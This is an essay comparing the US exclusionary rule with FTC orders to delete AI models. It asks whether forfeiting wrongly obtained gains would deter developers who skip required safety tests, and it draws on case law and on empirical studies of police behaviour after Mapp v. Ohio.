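# Does forcing developers to discard wrongly obtained capabilities deter unsafe AI development?

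## Excluded evidence and deleted models: the two remedies

The exclusionary rule generally bars US prosecutors from using evidence from an illegal search to prove a defendant's guilt at trial. Federal courts have applied the rule since 1914. Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement or model destruction, is an order to destroy a trained AI model because of how a company made or used it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued the first such order in 2019. Both remedies are forms of forfeiture, in the broad sense of any remedy that takes away what a wrong produced. Their defenders hope that people will not commit a wrong if they expect to lose what it produces.

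That hope bears on AI safety because a developer can save time and money by skipping a safety process. A safety process here means a test, review or safeguard that the developer must complete, by law or under its own commitments, before it trains, uses or releases a model. A regulator that finds out afterwards has to decide whether the developer may keep the model. Judges face much the same problem when police officers search a house without a warrant, and researchers have studied how police respond to the rulings for about fifty years.

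### How American courts came to exclude evidence

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants, which authorize searches, only with sworn information and a description of the place and the things sought. It sets no penalty for officials who ignore it, so judges had to create one.

In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), police arrested Weeks at the Kansas City railway station where he worked. Other officers went to his house, found the key where a neighbor told them to look, and took papers from his room. Later that day they returned with a US marshal, who took letters from a drawer. Nobody had a warrant. Weeks asked for his property before the trial, but the trial court returned only what had no bearing on the charge, and his letters were used to prosecute him for sending lottery tickets through the mail. The U.S. Supreme Court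 reversed his conviction. It reasoned that if officials could seize letters this way and use them against a citizen, the Fourth Amendment's protection "is of no value". The decision bound only federal officers.

Six years later, in *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), prosecutors tried to get around it. Federal officials arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at home, and while the two were in custody, other officials took every book and paper they found at the family company. A judge ordered the originals returned, but the government had already copied and photographed the important ones and used what it learned to draw up a new indictment. It then subpoenaed the originals. When the Silverthornes refused to hand them over, the trial court fined the company $250 for contempt and ordered Frederick jailed until he complied. The U.S. Supreme Court described the government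 as regretting the seizure but claiming the right to use the knowledge it had gained.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this. On the government's reading, he wrote, *Weeks* would mean only that "two steps are required instead of one". He held that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all". But he added that the facts do not become "sacred and inaccessible", and that the government may still prove them if it learns of them from an independent source. Later courts built on this limit. Lawyers call the rule that also excludes evidence derived from the original illegality the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, and they call the causal link to that illegality "taint". *Silverthorne* matters for AI because the ruling covered the advantage gained from the papers as well as the papers themselves. Regulators took the same step a century later, when they targeted the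 models that companies had built with unlawfully obtained data as well as the data itself.

The rule did not cover state and local police, who do most American policing, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Mapp v. Ohio* in 1961. In 1957, three Cleveland officers came to Dollree Mapp's home looking for a man wanted for questioning about a bombing. She called her lawyer and refused to let them in without a warrant. About three hours later, with reinforcements, they forced a door and held up a paper they said was a warrant. When she grabbed it, they wrestled it back, handcuffed her and searched the whole flat and the basement. The opinion does not mention that they found the man, but they found books and pictures that Ohio law classed as obscene, and Ohio convicted her of possessing them. The prosecution never produced a warrant at trial.

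In 1949 the Court held that the Fourth Amendment's protection extended to state searches, but it let each state choose its own remedy until *Mapp*. The *Mapp* opinion gives two practical reasons for excluding evidence. The first is that exclusion compels respect for the Constitution "by removing the incentive to disregard it", a phrase taken from a decision of the year before. The second is "the imperative of judicial integrity", which means that courts should not take part in lawbreaking by using what it yields. This second reason applies even if exclusion never changes any officer's behavior.

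### Deterrence becomes the whole justification

The U.S. Supreme Court weakened the integrity argument in *United States v. Calandra* (1974). Federal agents with a warrant for gambling records searched John Calandra's machine-tool company and found a card suggesting that he had made illegal high-interest loans. He refused to answer questions about it before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, and later challenged the search. A judge found the search unlawful and excused him from answering questions based on what the agents had taken. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had to answer. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that exclusion is a "judicially created remedy" whose "prime purpose" is to deter future police misconduct, and that it cannot restore the victim's lost privacy. He reasoned that courts should exclude evidence where doing so deters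 enough misconduct to justify the drawbacks. Excluding it from grand jury proceedings would add very little deterrence, in his view, because prosecutors already could not use it at trial.

Justice William Brennan's dissent called deterrence "at best only a hoped-for effect" of the rule. He argued that the judges who created the rule wanted to keep courts from becoming partners of lawbreakers and to assure the public that the government would not "profit from its lawless behavior". The majority conceded in a footnote that people disagreed about how well the rule worked in practice and that the Court had earlier found no statistics on the matter. It said it did not need to settle the point. Yet the Court had made the rule's reach depend on the size of its deterrent effect, which the Court did not try to measure.

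Verdict's legal column *Why Suppress Illegally Obtained Evidence?* traces the consequences over the next decades. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court refused to exclude evidence that police had found while reasonably relying on a warrant that later proved defective. The magistrate had made the mistake, and magistrates lose nothing when a prosecution fails, so exclusion would deter nobody. *Davis v. United States* (2011) applied the same logic to a car search that a binding appeals court ruling had permitted at the time. The search was unconstitutional under a decision issued while Davis's appeal was pending, but the revolver police found in his jacket stayed in evidence. By then the majority counted deterrence as the only benefit of exclusion, and exclusion had to "pay its way". *When Does the Exclusionary Rule Apply?* (Smith, 2022) says the Court has narrowed the rule but declined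 to abolish it.

### What a model keeps after the data are gone

Knowing what a trained model is helps explain why anyone would apply this idea to AI. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, gives a lawyer's account. Most modern systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. To train a model to read handwritten digits, for example, software gives it an image, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The software repeats this over a very large set of examples. The final weights determine what the model produces for any new input.

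A large model may have hundreds of billions of weights, and finding good values for them is expensive. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy, license or sell the model after erasing every example it learned from, so an order to delete only the data leaves the developer with most of the benefit of having used it. Some of the data may also remain in the weights, because models sometimes memorize passages or pictures and reproduce them almost exactly.

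### The Cambridge Analytica order

The case that made this clear involved a fairly primitive model by present standards. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted to target American voters by personality. University researchers had found that they could predict people's personality traits from their "likes" of public Facebook pages. According to Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 ruling, an academic named Aleksandr Kogan built an app that offered people a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their Facebook data. Half of the participants at first refused to share. The app then added a statement that it would not download their names or anything else that identified them. This was false, because it collected their Facebook user IDs.

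About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had neither taken the survey nor consented. Kogan trained an algorithm on participants' survey answers and likes so that it could score people from likes alone, then ran it on the friends. The company matched the scores to voter records.

Facebook demanded in December 2015 that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate certified that they had, but the FTC found that people or organizations still held the data, or models based on it, years later. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 therefore required Cambridge Analytica to destroy both the data the app had collected and any "work product, including any algorithms or equations", built even partly on that data. The company had ten days from the order's effective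 date, with more time for material that a government agency held or needed kept, and had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. The order also barred it from "receiving any benefit" from the data or from information derived from it.

The order is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued the other side. Phillips based the order on the Commission's general power to stop deceptive practices and to write orders broad enough to prevent similar practices. He did not explain when a model should be destroyed. The FTC has since used similar language in orders against other companies.

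### Taking away the gain

FTC commissioners explained why a company should lose algorithms built with wrongly obtained data. Two months before the order, the agency had fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, partly because the fine let YouTube keep a predictive algorithm that the data had improved. In a later case he praised an order that made a company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", a phrase that echoes the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine in criminal law. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it.

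The principle that wrongdoers should not keep their gains underlies disgorgement, an old remedy by which courts make them give those gains up. It is also close to what Brennan said about government searches. But to apply the principle, somebody has to trace the gain back to the wrong, and the two remedies differ sharply here.

Judges suppress evidence item by item. They exclude the letters from the illegal search and whatever the letters led to, but the prosecutor keeps any evidence with a separate lawful origin, and exceptions admit evidence whose link to the search was weak or made no difference. Suppression also blocks only certain uses, as in Calandra's case. The FTC's formula is blunter because it covers work product that originated "in part" from the data. Wilf-Townsend calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful photograph among a billion lawful ones would condemn the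 whole model for every use, even if the photograph contributed nothing. Traditional disgorgement requires a causal link and a sum in proportion to the unjust gain, so he thinks the word is a poor fit for what the FTC does. He seems right, at least for very large models where any single source of data contributes little of the value. The question hardly arose for Cambridge Analytica's algorithm, since nearly all of its data came from the app.

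### What deterrence is, and what it isn't

To deter someone is to make them refrain from an act because they fear the consequences. A sanction can deter the person who suffers it from reoffending (specific deterrence), or deter others who see what happened to that person (general deterrence). The Cambridge Analytica order could hardly have deterred the company itself, which was being wound up, so any deterrent effect would have been on other companies.

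The strength of a deterrent depends on how likely the sanction is, how large it is and how soon it comes. The first two combine in a simple way for an actor who weighs only money. Suppose a wrong brings a gain *G*, the chance of a sanction is *p*, and the sanction costs *L*. The wrong stops paying when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If the sanction only takes back the gain, then *L* equals *G*, and the inequality fails whenever *p* is less than 1. A company that stands to gain $100 million, with a one-in-four chance of losing it, still expects to gain $75 million. Verdict compares this to a shop sign warning thieves that they might not be able to keep what they steal. On this view, suppression is better described as withholding a reward than as punishment, and it works only if courts withhold the reward consistently. Model deletion can be harsher because the developer loses the model along with the lawful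 data, computing time and labor that went into it, so *L* may be well above *G*.

The speed of a remedy matters because gains are difficult to take away once a company has used them. Kogan's app gathered most of its data in the summer of 2014, and the FTC's final order against Cambridge Analytica came more than five years later. By then the company had sold its services and collapsed.

Remedies often have two aims besides deterrence, compensating victims and removing a danger, and these can be mistaken for deterrence. Neither exclusion nor deletion compensates victims. Calandra's majority pointed victims of unlawful searches to lawsuits for damages, and nobody whose profile Kogan harvested received anything from the destruction of his algorithm. Margot Kaminski, reviewing recent scholarship for the law journal Jotwell in 2025, credits Christina Lee with recognizing, in *Beyond Algorithmic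 Disgorgement*, that the FTC had been using deletion to remove dangers as well as to deter. When the agency acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, it objected to how the company used facial recognition as well as how it had obtained the data. Lee compares that kind of order to a product recall, which requires a hazardous defect but no wrongdoing.

Deterring misconduct and removing dangerous models can call for different decisions. If a developer skips a required safety test and releases a model that turns out to be harmless, a regulator concerned only with danger would leave the model alone, but one that wanted to deter other developers would have a reason to withdraw it. If a developer runs every required test honestly and still releases a dangerous model, the regulator should withdraw it because of the danger, even though there is no misconduct to deter.

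### Three wrongs a developer can commit

Forfeiture suits some kinds of developer wrongdoing better than others. When a company trains a model on unlawful data, a regulator can identify the photographs or profiles and argue about how much they contributed to the model.

Exceeding a legal limit on training is different because the excess training itself produces the extra ability. Suppose a law capped the computing power that a developer could spend on one model without permission, and a developer exceeded the cap. Developers commonly save copies of a model during training, so a regulator could order a capability rollback, which is a return to a version saved before the developer exceeded the cap. This would remove the gain without destroying the rest of the model.

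Skipping a safety process leaves no such trace in the model. Suppose outside experts must check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before its developer releases it, and the developer releases it unchecked. Skipping the check changes none of the model's weights. If the experts had checked the model and found nothing, the developer would have released the same model some weeks later. By skipping the check, it gains those weeks, saves the cost of the test, and avoids the risk of a bad result. If the law required the check before training began, the developer has a weaker claim to the model because it had no right to start training when it did, but even then no one could identify anything unlawful in the model itself.

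Deletion orders were developed to deal with unlawful data, but whether forfeiture deters unsafe AI development is mainly a question about skipped safety processes. The police cases are in one respect the closer precedent for these, because the marshal in Kansas City skipped a step the law required before he opened the drawer, and the letters he found were genuine.

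## The main views on whether taking away the gain deters

People who defend forfeiture as a deterrent argue that officers have little reason to search illegally if they cannot use what they find. Critics answer that the loss falls on someone other than the officer, and that the rule does too much harm to the public. A third group thinks deterrence is the wrong question, because courts should refuse illegally obtained evidence even if refusing it never changes how anyone behaves. All three positions developed in debates about the police, and each has a rough counterpart in debates about AI.

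### Forfeiture removes the motive

*Mapp* took its phrase about removing the incentive to disregard the Constitution from *Elkins v. United States* (1960). Before *Elkins*, federal prosecutors could not use evidence seized illegally by federal officers, but they could use it if state officers had seized it and handed it over. Lawyers called this the "silver platter" doctrine. *The Exclusionary Rule and the Meaning of Separation of Powers* (Grant, 1991) describes the "unseemly cooperation" that resulted. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Elkins*, reasoning that exclusion was necessary "to compel respect for the constitutional guaranty in the only effective available way".

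Those words make two claims, that exclusion works and that nothing else does. To support the second, Kamisar (2003), in *In Defense of the Search and Seizure Exclusionary Rule*, relies on how police reacted when courts adopted exclusion. California adopted the rule on its own in 1955, in *People v. Cahan*. Los Angeles officers had testified openly that they planted listening devices in defendants' homes and entered buildings without warrants by breaking windows and kicking in doors. Thirteen years earlier, Justice Roger Traynor had written an opinion allowing illegally seized evidence. In *Cahan*, he wrote the opinion excluding it, because other remedies had "completely failed" to make the police comply.

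New York allowed illegally seized evidence in court until *Mapp*. Its police commissioner, Michael Murphy, later compared such decisions to "tidal waves and earthquakes" and recalled retraining everyone from top administrators to foot patrolmen. His deputy, Leonard Reisman, told officers they were learning search law so late in their careers because nobody used to take out search warrants. State courts accepted the evidence anyway, he said, "so the feeling was, why bother?" Unreasonable searches were already unlawful in New York, and in theory victims could sue the officers and superiors could discipline them. Kamisar infers that these threats had almost no effect. Just before *Mapp*, 24 states still admitted illegally seized evidence, and he says none of them had developed an effective alternative to excluding it.

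Commissioners had reason to exaggerate the upheaval, and a retraining program does not prove that officers searched differently afterwards. But Reisman's remark shows how forfeiture could work. His officers could often have obtained the same evidence lawfully by applying for a warrant, which took some time and paperwork. They didn't apply because they lost nothing by searching without one.

A lawful alternative changes the arithmetic of deterrence. Suppose that a wrongdoer who risks losing a gain *G* with probability *p* could have had the same gain lawfully at an extra cost *w*. The lawful route is then the better choice whenever

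*p* × *G* > *w*.

Suppose a developer must complete a safety test before releasing a model. The model is worth $100 million, the test and the delay cost $2 million, and the developer is sure that the model will pass. If a developer caught skipping the test loses the whole $100 million, testing is the better choice whenever the chance of getting caught is above 2%. Now suppose the developer thinks the model has only a 70% chance of passing, and that a model that fails earns nothing. Testing is then worth $68 million on average, and skipping the test pays better unless the chance of getting caught is above 32%. Forfeiture therefore deters a developer that wants to save a few weeks much more easily than it deters the more dangerous developer that is afraid of the result.

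Fines or damages could also make the lawful route cheaper than the unlawful one. In *The Virtues and Vices of the Exclusionary Rule*, Stuntz (1997) argues that excluding evidence works better for the police. A search based on barely enough evidence may be excellent police work, but with slightly less evidence it would be unconstitutional. Officers earn a salary, so they gain little from making one more lawful search. If they risk paying damages for a bad search, they can protect themselves by searching less, which leaves free some criminals they would have caught. In his view, making the city pay instead doesn't help. A city that faces large damages claims over a public swimming pool may close the pool, and a city that faces them over its police may withdraw officers from the neighborhoods where lawsuits are most likely.

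Stuntz argues that exclusion avoids this problem because the officer loses "the very thing he gained from the illegal search, and no more". Courts can therefore apply it to ordinary violations as well as outrageous ones, and the police gradually learn from the rulings where the line is. Exclusion is also easy to administer. Hardly anyone sues over an illegal search of a car trunk, since no jury would award much for it, but a defendant facing prison has good reason to challenge the same search and already has a lawyer. Kamisar quotes Stuntz's observation that such claims are easy to raise and take little investigation. The judge only has to decide whether the search was legal and what evidence it produced, without putting a dollar value on lost privacy.

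Supporters of model deletion make a similar case against relying on fines. FTC commissioner Chopra complained that large companies had come to treat repeated violations as "the cost of doing business". In his YouTube dissent, he argued that it is hard to set a fine high enough when the misconduct is part of a lucrative business. Wilf-Townsend, setting out the case for deletion, explains that it spares the regulator some of that work. If the model embodies the gain, destroying the model removes the gain without anyone having to estimate its value. Commissioner Slaughter hoped companies would learn from the orders that collecting data illegally to train AI was "not worth it".

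Several legal scholars agree, and Wilf-Townsend collects their arguments. Tiffany Li proposes making deletion a right under privacy law, which would raise the risk to companies enough to make them more careful. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters say deletion would discourage companies from collecting data indiscriminately and encourage them to account for what is in their datasets. They also value the severity of deletion, because technology companies have far more information and power than the agencies that police them.

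Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) develop the point about incentives furthest in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*. They dispute the idea that a developer can put things right after training by filtering a model's outputs or by "unlearning", which means adjusting the weights to remove the influence of particular data. They argue that even if unlearning worked perfectly, and the model behaved exactly like one that never saw the disputed data, the developer would keep the money it saved by not paying for a license and any advantage from reaching the market sooner. If a developer that is caught stands to lose only its dataset, unlawful copying is rational whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the license fee.

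They conclude that the remedy must sometimes apply to the model itself. If a source turns out to be unauthorized, they recommend a capability rollback to a version from before the developer used it, followed by retraining without it. They acknowledge that their legal premise, that unlicensed training infringes copyright, is disputed, but their argument about incentives applies to any unlawful shortcut. That argument also counts against rollback as a complete remedy, because the developer keeps the revenue and customers it won before the rollback.

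Stuntz's reasons for preferring mild penalties apply less well to AI. Unlike a salaried police officer, a developer stands to profit a great deal from each successful model, so the prospect of a penalty is less likely to make it give up lawful work. Stuntz also admired exclusion for taking away only what the wrong produced, whereas deleting a whole model often takes much more. By his reasoning, developers could face heavier penalties than police officers without much loss to the public, as long as they could tell what the law required and comply with it.

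### The loss misses the wrongdoer and costs too much

Chief Justice Warren Burger made the best-known case against excluding illegally obtained evidence in his dissent from *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents of Federal Bureau of Narcotics* (1971). The majority allowed victims of unlawful searches by federal agents to sue for damages. Burger thought Congress should create such remedies, and he used his dissent to criticize the remedy courts already had, which was exclusion.

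Burger's main complaint was that excluding evidence punishes the wrong person. The officer who made the illegal search isn't penalized, and police departments rarely discipline him for it. The prosecutor loses the case, but prosecutors don't run police departments and seldom take part in searches. Burger said defenders of the rule imagine law enforcement as a single enterprise in which penalizing one part corrects another. He also doubted that officers learn much from the rulings, because judges themselves disagree about what is reasonable, and the final decision often comes years after the search and may never reach the officer.

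Burger also complained that exclusion imposes the same penalty for every degree of error. Releasing a mouse in a schoolroom and releasing a tiger there may both be illegal, he wrote, but no rational person would punish them alike. Yet courts inflicted "capital punishment" on evidence whether the officer had deliberately broken into a house or had failed to say a few words at the door. The public suffered when guilty people went free, which he called a "monstrous price" in *Coolidge v. New Hampshire*, decided the same day.

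Burger says in one passage that no evidence shows the rule deters, and in a later one that it "demonstrably" has not deterred deliberate violations. The first claim doesn't establish the second. He wanted to keep the rule until Congress created a workable way for victims to claim compensation from the government, because he feared that abolishing it sooner would make the police think all limits had gone.

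Defenders of the exclusionary rule have mostly responded to the claim that it does too much harm. Bandes, writing for the American Constitution Society, says this has always been the objection, and that critics have never argued that the rule fails to enforce the Fourth Amendment. But Burger argued exactly that in his dissent. A better reply is that if officers had obeyed the law and not searched, they wouldn't have found the evidence, and the same criminal would have gone free. Stuntz says that any effective limit on searches lets some criminals escape, and that exclusion only lets the public see a few of them leave the courthouse. He counts this as an advantage, because judges have to face the consequences of the rules they write. Kamisar adds that judges very rarely exclude evidence in murder and rape cases. Neither reply answers Burger's point about disproportion, since an officer who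 could easily have complied may lose a sound case over a small mistake.

Courts can exclude evidence only if there is a trial, and critics such as the constitutional scholar Akhil Reed Amar stress that police often search or seize things without planning to prosecute. Kamisar accepts this but says nothing stops a city from disciplining officers in those cases as well. Stuntz admires the rule as a remedy but thinks this limit has distorted the law. When Los Angeles officers beat Rodney King in 1991, they weren't looking for evidence, so there was nothing to suppress. Judges mostly hear complaints from defendants on whom the police found something, so they have written an enormous body of law about searches of glove compartments and paper bags, and very little about police violence, which Stuntz considers the more serious problem.

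Something similar could happen with AI. Unlawful data is an obvious thing for a regulator to order deleted, but a developer that skips a safety process gains mainly time, which can't be deleted. A regulator whose strongest remedy is deletion may therefore write detailed rules about datasets and few about testing.

Burger's complaint about who bears the penalty has less force against a company, because the company that broke the law owns the model and loses it. His complaint about uniform penalties has more force. Wilf-Townsend makes the same objection to the FTC's "no bad bytes" rule, using the example of a single 500-word blog post.

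The post's share could be very small. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the usual rate of about 100 tokens for every 75 words, the post is roughly 667 tokens, or one part in 19.5 billion. If the estimated $78 million cost of training is spread evenly over the tokens, the post accounts for four-tenths of a cent. The complete works of Shakespeare, at about 1.18 million tokens, account for about $7.

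An even spread is crude, because good text is worth more than bad. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's performance depends heavily on a small amount of high-quality material. But even if this post were a million times as valuable as the average text of its length, its share would be only about $4,000, while the developer would lose the whole model under the FTC's wording.

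A penalty on that scale would give developers a motive to avoid unlawful data, but they may not be able to. They often buy or download datasets that other people assembled, and nobody can trace every item in trillions of tokens. The only sure way to avoid the penalty might be not to train large models, and Wilf-Townsend concludes that investing in them would then make no sense even if they benefited society. He also worries that anyone with a small but valid claim could sue, threaten a company's main asset, and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. He accepts that penalties should exceed the harm where regulators miss many violations, but thinks they should still bear some relation to it. He would therefore have courts ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data and how culpable the developer was.

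He concedes that the FTC's actual orders have been defensible. In 2021, the agency ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to destroy face recognition models trained on pictures from users it had misled. Those pictures probably supplied much of the models' value. He objects to what the formula would allow in a case about a large general-purpose model.

How far the chilling argument applies to safety processes depends on whether a developer can reliably comply. Deleting a $100 million model over a skipped $2 million test is also disproportionate in dollar terms, but the developer knows whether it ran the test and can avoid the penalty by running it. The threat of deletion would discourage useful work only if the duty were vague, or if developers feared losing a model over a trivial paperwork defect. The chilling argument is therefore much weaker for a clear duty to run a specified test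 than for one bad blog post.

### Deterrence is the wrong test

Kamisar framed the third position as a question in the title of a 1983 article, asking whether the exclusionary rule should rest on a "principled basis" instead of an "empirical proposition". One such principle is judicial integrity, which the Supreme Court gave as its second reason in *Mapp*. Traynor had invoked it earlier in *Cahan*, where he objected that admitting illegally seized evidence had required courts "to participate in, and in effect condone" what the police were doing.

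Grant gives this position its most careful defense. She accepts that judges should weigh privacy against law enforcement, and consult empirical studies, when they decide which searches are unreasonable. Once they have decided that a search was unconstitutional, she thinks they should stop weighing. Studies of police behavior cannot tell a court what to do when another branch of government has violated the Constitution. The American system divides the power to punish, so police and prosecutors need a court's cooperation to convict anyone. If the court uses the evidence, the government as a whole has punished someone by unconstitutional means. On her account, the Constitution therefore requires courts to exclude the evidence, even when the benefits of doing so seem small.

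Grant distinguishes this from the better-known argument about judicial integrity, which Justices Holmes and Brandeis made in their dissents in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), a wiretapping case. Holmes thought it less evil for some criminals to escape than for the government to "play an ignoble part". She finds this argument weaker because it makes exclusion a policy, and judges can always balance one policy against another.

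Burger replied to the integrity argument in *Bivens*. He wrote that if the government gave victims another effective remedy, it would be hard to see how a court endorses an illegal search merely by hearing the evidence. This is a fair answer to Holmes if the other remedy exists, but Burger admitted that lawsuits against officers had not worked well. His reply doesn't answer Grant, who thinks a conviction based on that evidence is itself a constitutional wrong.

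Supporters of this view have to concede that excluding evidence might not change how police behave, and they can't use a fall in illegal searches as an argument for it. Exclusion also doesn't help an innocent person whose house the police searched without finding anything, because no trial follows and there is no evidence for a judge to exclude. Anyone who wants fewer illegal searches still has to find out what would reduce them.

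The integrity argument is hard to apply to AI developers because a regulator that lets a company keep an unlawfully trained model doesn't use the model itself, whereas a judge who admits stolen letters uses them to convict someone. The argument would have some force if a public agency bought the model or ran its own services on it, but most cases don't involve this.

A stronger reason for ignoring deterrence is that the model itself may be dangerous, which is why Lee compares deletion to a product recall. Wilf-Townsend describes two ways a model can keep causing harm after its developer has deleted the data. It may reproduce what it memorized, as when Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text, word for word, from OpenAI's ChatGPT. People may also use it to infer private facts, such as health or sexual orientation, even about people whose data the developer never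 had. A fine might not stop either harm, because a company can pay once and keep using a profitable model. Deleting the model stops the company's own use at once, whether or not it deters other developers.

This justification is limited too, because it supports deletion only when deletion removes the danger, and sometimes it can't. Wilf-Townsend notes that if the developer has published the model's weights, a court order against the developer won't reach the copies that other people have downloaded. And if a filter or further training would make the model safe, concern about danger is no reason to destroy it.

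When a developer skips safety testing, often nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous. A regulator could reasonably order the developer to withdraw the model as a precaution until it has been tested. But if the model passes, there is no longer a safety reason to withhold it. The developer puts it back on sale, having lost roughly the time and money that testing before release would have taken. A developer that expected nothing worse would have little reason to test before release, since it might never get caught.

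### The facts in dispute

Supporters and critics of forfeiture disagree partly over values, because they differ on how bad it is to free a burglar or destroy a model. But much of their disagreement is about facts, and evidence could narrow it.

The most direct evidence would show whether police behaved differently once courts began to exclude what they had found illegally. Murphy compared the effect to an earthquake, while Burger saw no proof of any effect, and both spoke before researchers had studied the question much. Deterrence also depends on who bears the loss. Burger's argument depends on officers caring little when a prosecutor loses a case. A company forced to discard a model bears that loss itself, but the manager who decided to skip a test may have collected a bonus and left by then.

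Forfeiture also fails if the wrongdoer can keep the gain in another way. Before *Elkins*, federal prosecutors could use evidence that state police had seized illegally. An AI developer might train a successor on the outputs of a wrongly obtained model, a technique called distillation, and then delete the original as ordered. Or it might argue that it should keep the capability because it would have reached it lawfully anyway. If courts accept that argument readily, they weaken forfeiture where it should work best, against developers that could have obtained the capability lawfully and cheaply but chose not to.

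The calculations above also assume that someone would order the developer to discard what it gained. The FTC has not always done so. In 2023 it charged Amazon with unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from Alexa devices, but according to Wilf-Townsend it let Amazon keep the models already trained on them. Developers who expect regulators to hesitate before ordering the deletion of a model worth billions will take the threat less seriously.

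Finally, forfeiture has to work better than the alternatives. Kamisar's case for exclusion rests heavily on the failure of lawsuits and police discipline, and Stuntz's rests heavily on the harm that large damages awards would do. AI developers are wealthy and profit directly from their models, so fines or orders that delay a product might deter them with less loss than destroying the model.

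## What studies of the police found

Chief Justice Burger had one substantial study to cite when he wrote in 1971 that no evidence showed the exclusionary rule deterred the police. Dallin Oaks, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, had used a three-month government grant to gather the existing research and add some of his own. Oaks (1970), in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, found that judges had relied on deterrence for decades without citing any substantial evidence for it. He wrote that his data fell short of an "empirical substantiation or refutation of the deterrent effect" of the rule, but he ended the article by arguing that the rule should be abolished.

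### Why illegal searches are hard to count

Researchers cannot reliably count illegal searches before and after a state adopts the rule, because police mostly keep records of what they find. When an officer illegally searches someone's pockets and finds nothing, there is usually no arrest, charge or hearing. Researchers have therefore used other measures, such as arrests, seized property, search warrants and motions to suppress, which are defendants' requests that a judge exclude evidence. All of these can change even if the number of illegal searches does not. If drug arrests fall, officers may have stopped making illegal searches, but they may also have become too cautious about lawful ones, or people may be buying fewer drugs.

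*Mapp* imposed the rule on about half the states on a single day in June 1961, so its effects are also hard to separate from anything else that changed in those states in the early 1960s. The other states can serve as a comparison, but they had already adopted the rule themselves and may have differed in other ways.

Meanwhile, the law on searches kept changing. Bradley Canon, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, pointed out in *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?* (1974) that *Mapp* excluded illegally seized evidence without defining which searches were illegal. He noted that many states at first used loose definitions that let the police keep their old habits. The U.S. Supreme Court filled in the details over the next decade. In *Chimel v. California* (1969), it ruled that officers making an arrest could search only the suspect and the area within reach. The same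 search might therefore have been acceptable in 1962 but a violation in 1972.

Canon also argued that people adapt to Supreme Court decisions slowly. Anyone who judged school desegregation by the figures for 1956, two years after the Court ordered it, would have called it a failure. He was right that early studies could miss a delayed effect, but waiting longer also makes the rule's effect harder to prove, because more other things change in the meantime.

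Observers can see some of what the records leave out. In the mid-1960s, the sociologists Donald Black and Albert Reiss studied encounters between police and citizens in Boston, Chicago and Washington, D.C. According to Canon, officers made searches in about a fifth of these encounters, and the observers thought nearly two-thirds of those searches were necessary. But Black and Reiss didn't judge whether the searches were legal. They also couldn't make a comparison with a city that lacked the exclusionary rule, because it applied in every American city by then.

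### Arrests and seizures around 1961

Oaks chose Cincinnati for his main comparison because its police kept unusually thorough records. It was also in Ohio, where *Mapp* began and where courts had admitted illegally seized evidence until that decision. He looked at weapons, narcotics and gambling offenses because prosecutions for them usually depend on evidence found in a search. Between 1956 and 1967, arrests and convictions for weapons and narcotics rose and fell with no apparent relation to the decision. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year before *Mapp* to 308 a year afterwards, but the police had already begun cutting back gambling raids in 1959.

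He also used the department's register of seized property. In the eighteen months after *Mapp*, officers seized about as many guns, knives and drugs as in the eighteen months before. They seized about 40% less gambling equipment for use as evidence, which is close to what one would expect from the roughly 36% drop in raids. But the number of cards and dice they confiscated without intending to use them in court fell by 82%. Oaks thought *Mapp* might have contributed to this, though the decline had started earlier. That would be strange, because officers who aren't planning a prosecution lose nothing when evidence is excluded.

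Officers had told Oaks that they often needed to break the search rules to recover stolen goods. If *Mapp* had made them follow those rules more often, they should have recovered less. He compared Cincinnati with Toronto, where courts had no exclusionary rule. From 1962 to 1967 the two forces recovered similar shares of stolen property, and each did better in three of the six years. But Cincinnati's share fell every year from 1963 while Toronto's rose, which Oaks thought might be a delayed effect of *Mapp*. With only two cities, the difference might equally have been due to chance local events.

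Canon thought Oaks had relied too heavily on one city. He collected arrest figures for 14 cities in states that had to adopt the exclusionary rule after *Mapp*, and found that the response varied widely. In five cities, including Cincinnati, Boston and New York, he saw little sign of an effect. He saw a marked effect in Baltimore, Buffalo and Philadelphia, and perhaps in Akron. Results in the other five were mixed. Gambling arrests fell in 11 of the 14 cities, a drop he thought too widespread to have purely local causes.

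Canon's most dramatic case was Baltimore, where narcotics arrests fell from 502 in 1960 to 221 in 1961, and weapons arrests from 1,559 to 936. He thought it would be hard to attribute most of this to anything but the exclusionary rule. But the Court didn't decide *Mapp* until June 19, 1961, and at the previous year's pace the Baltimore police would have made more than 230 narcotics arrests by then, which is more than they recorded in all of 1961. Either the decline began before the decision or the department changed how it counted arrests. Overall, Canon claimed only that the arrest figures did not support the conclusion that the rule had no effect.

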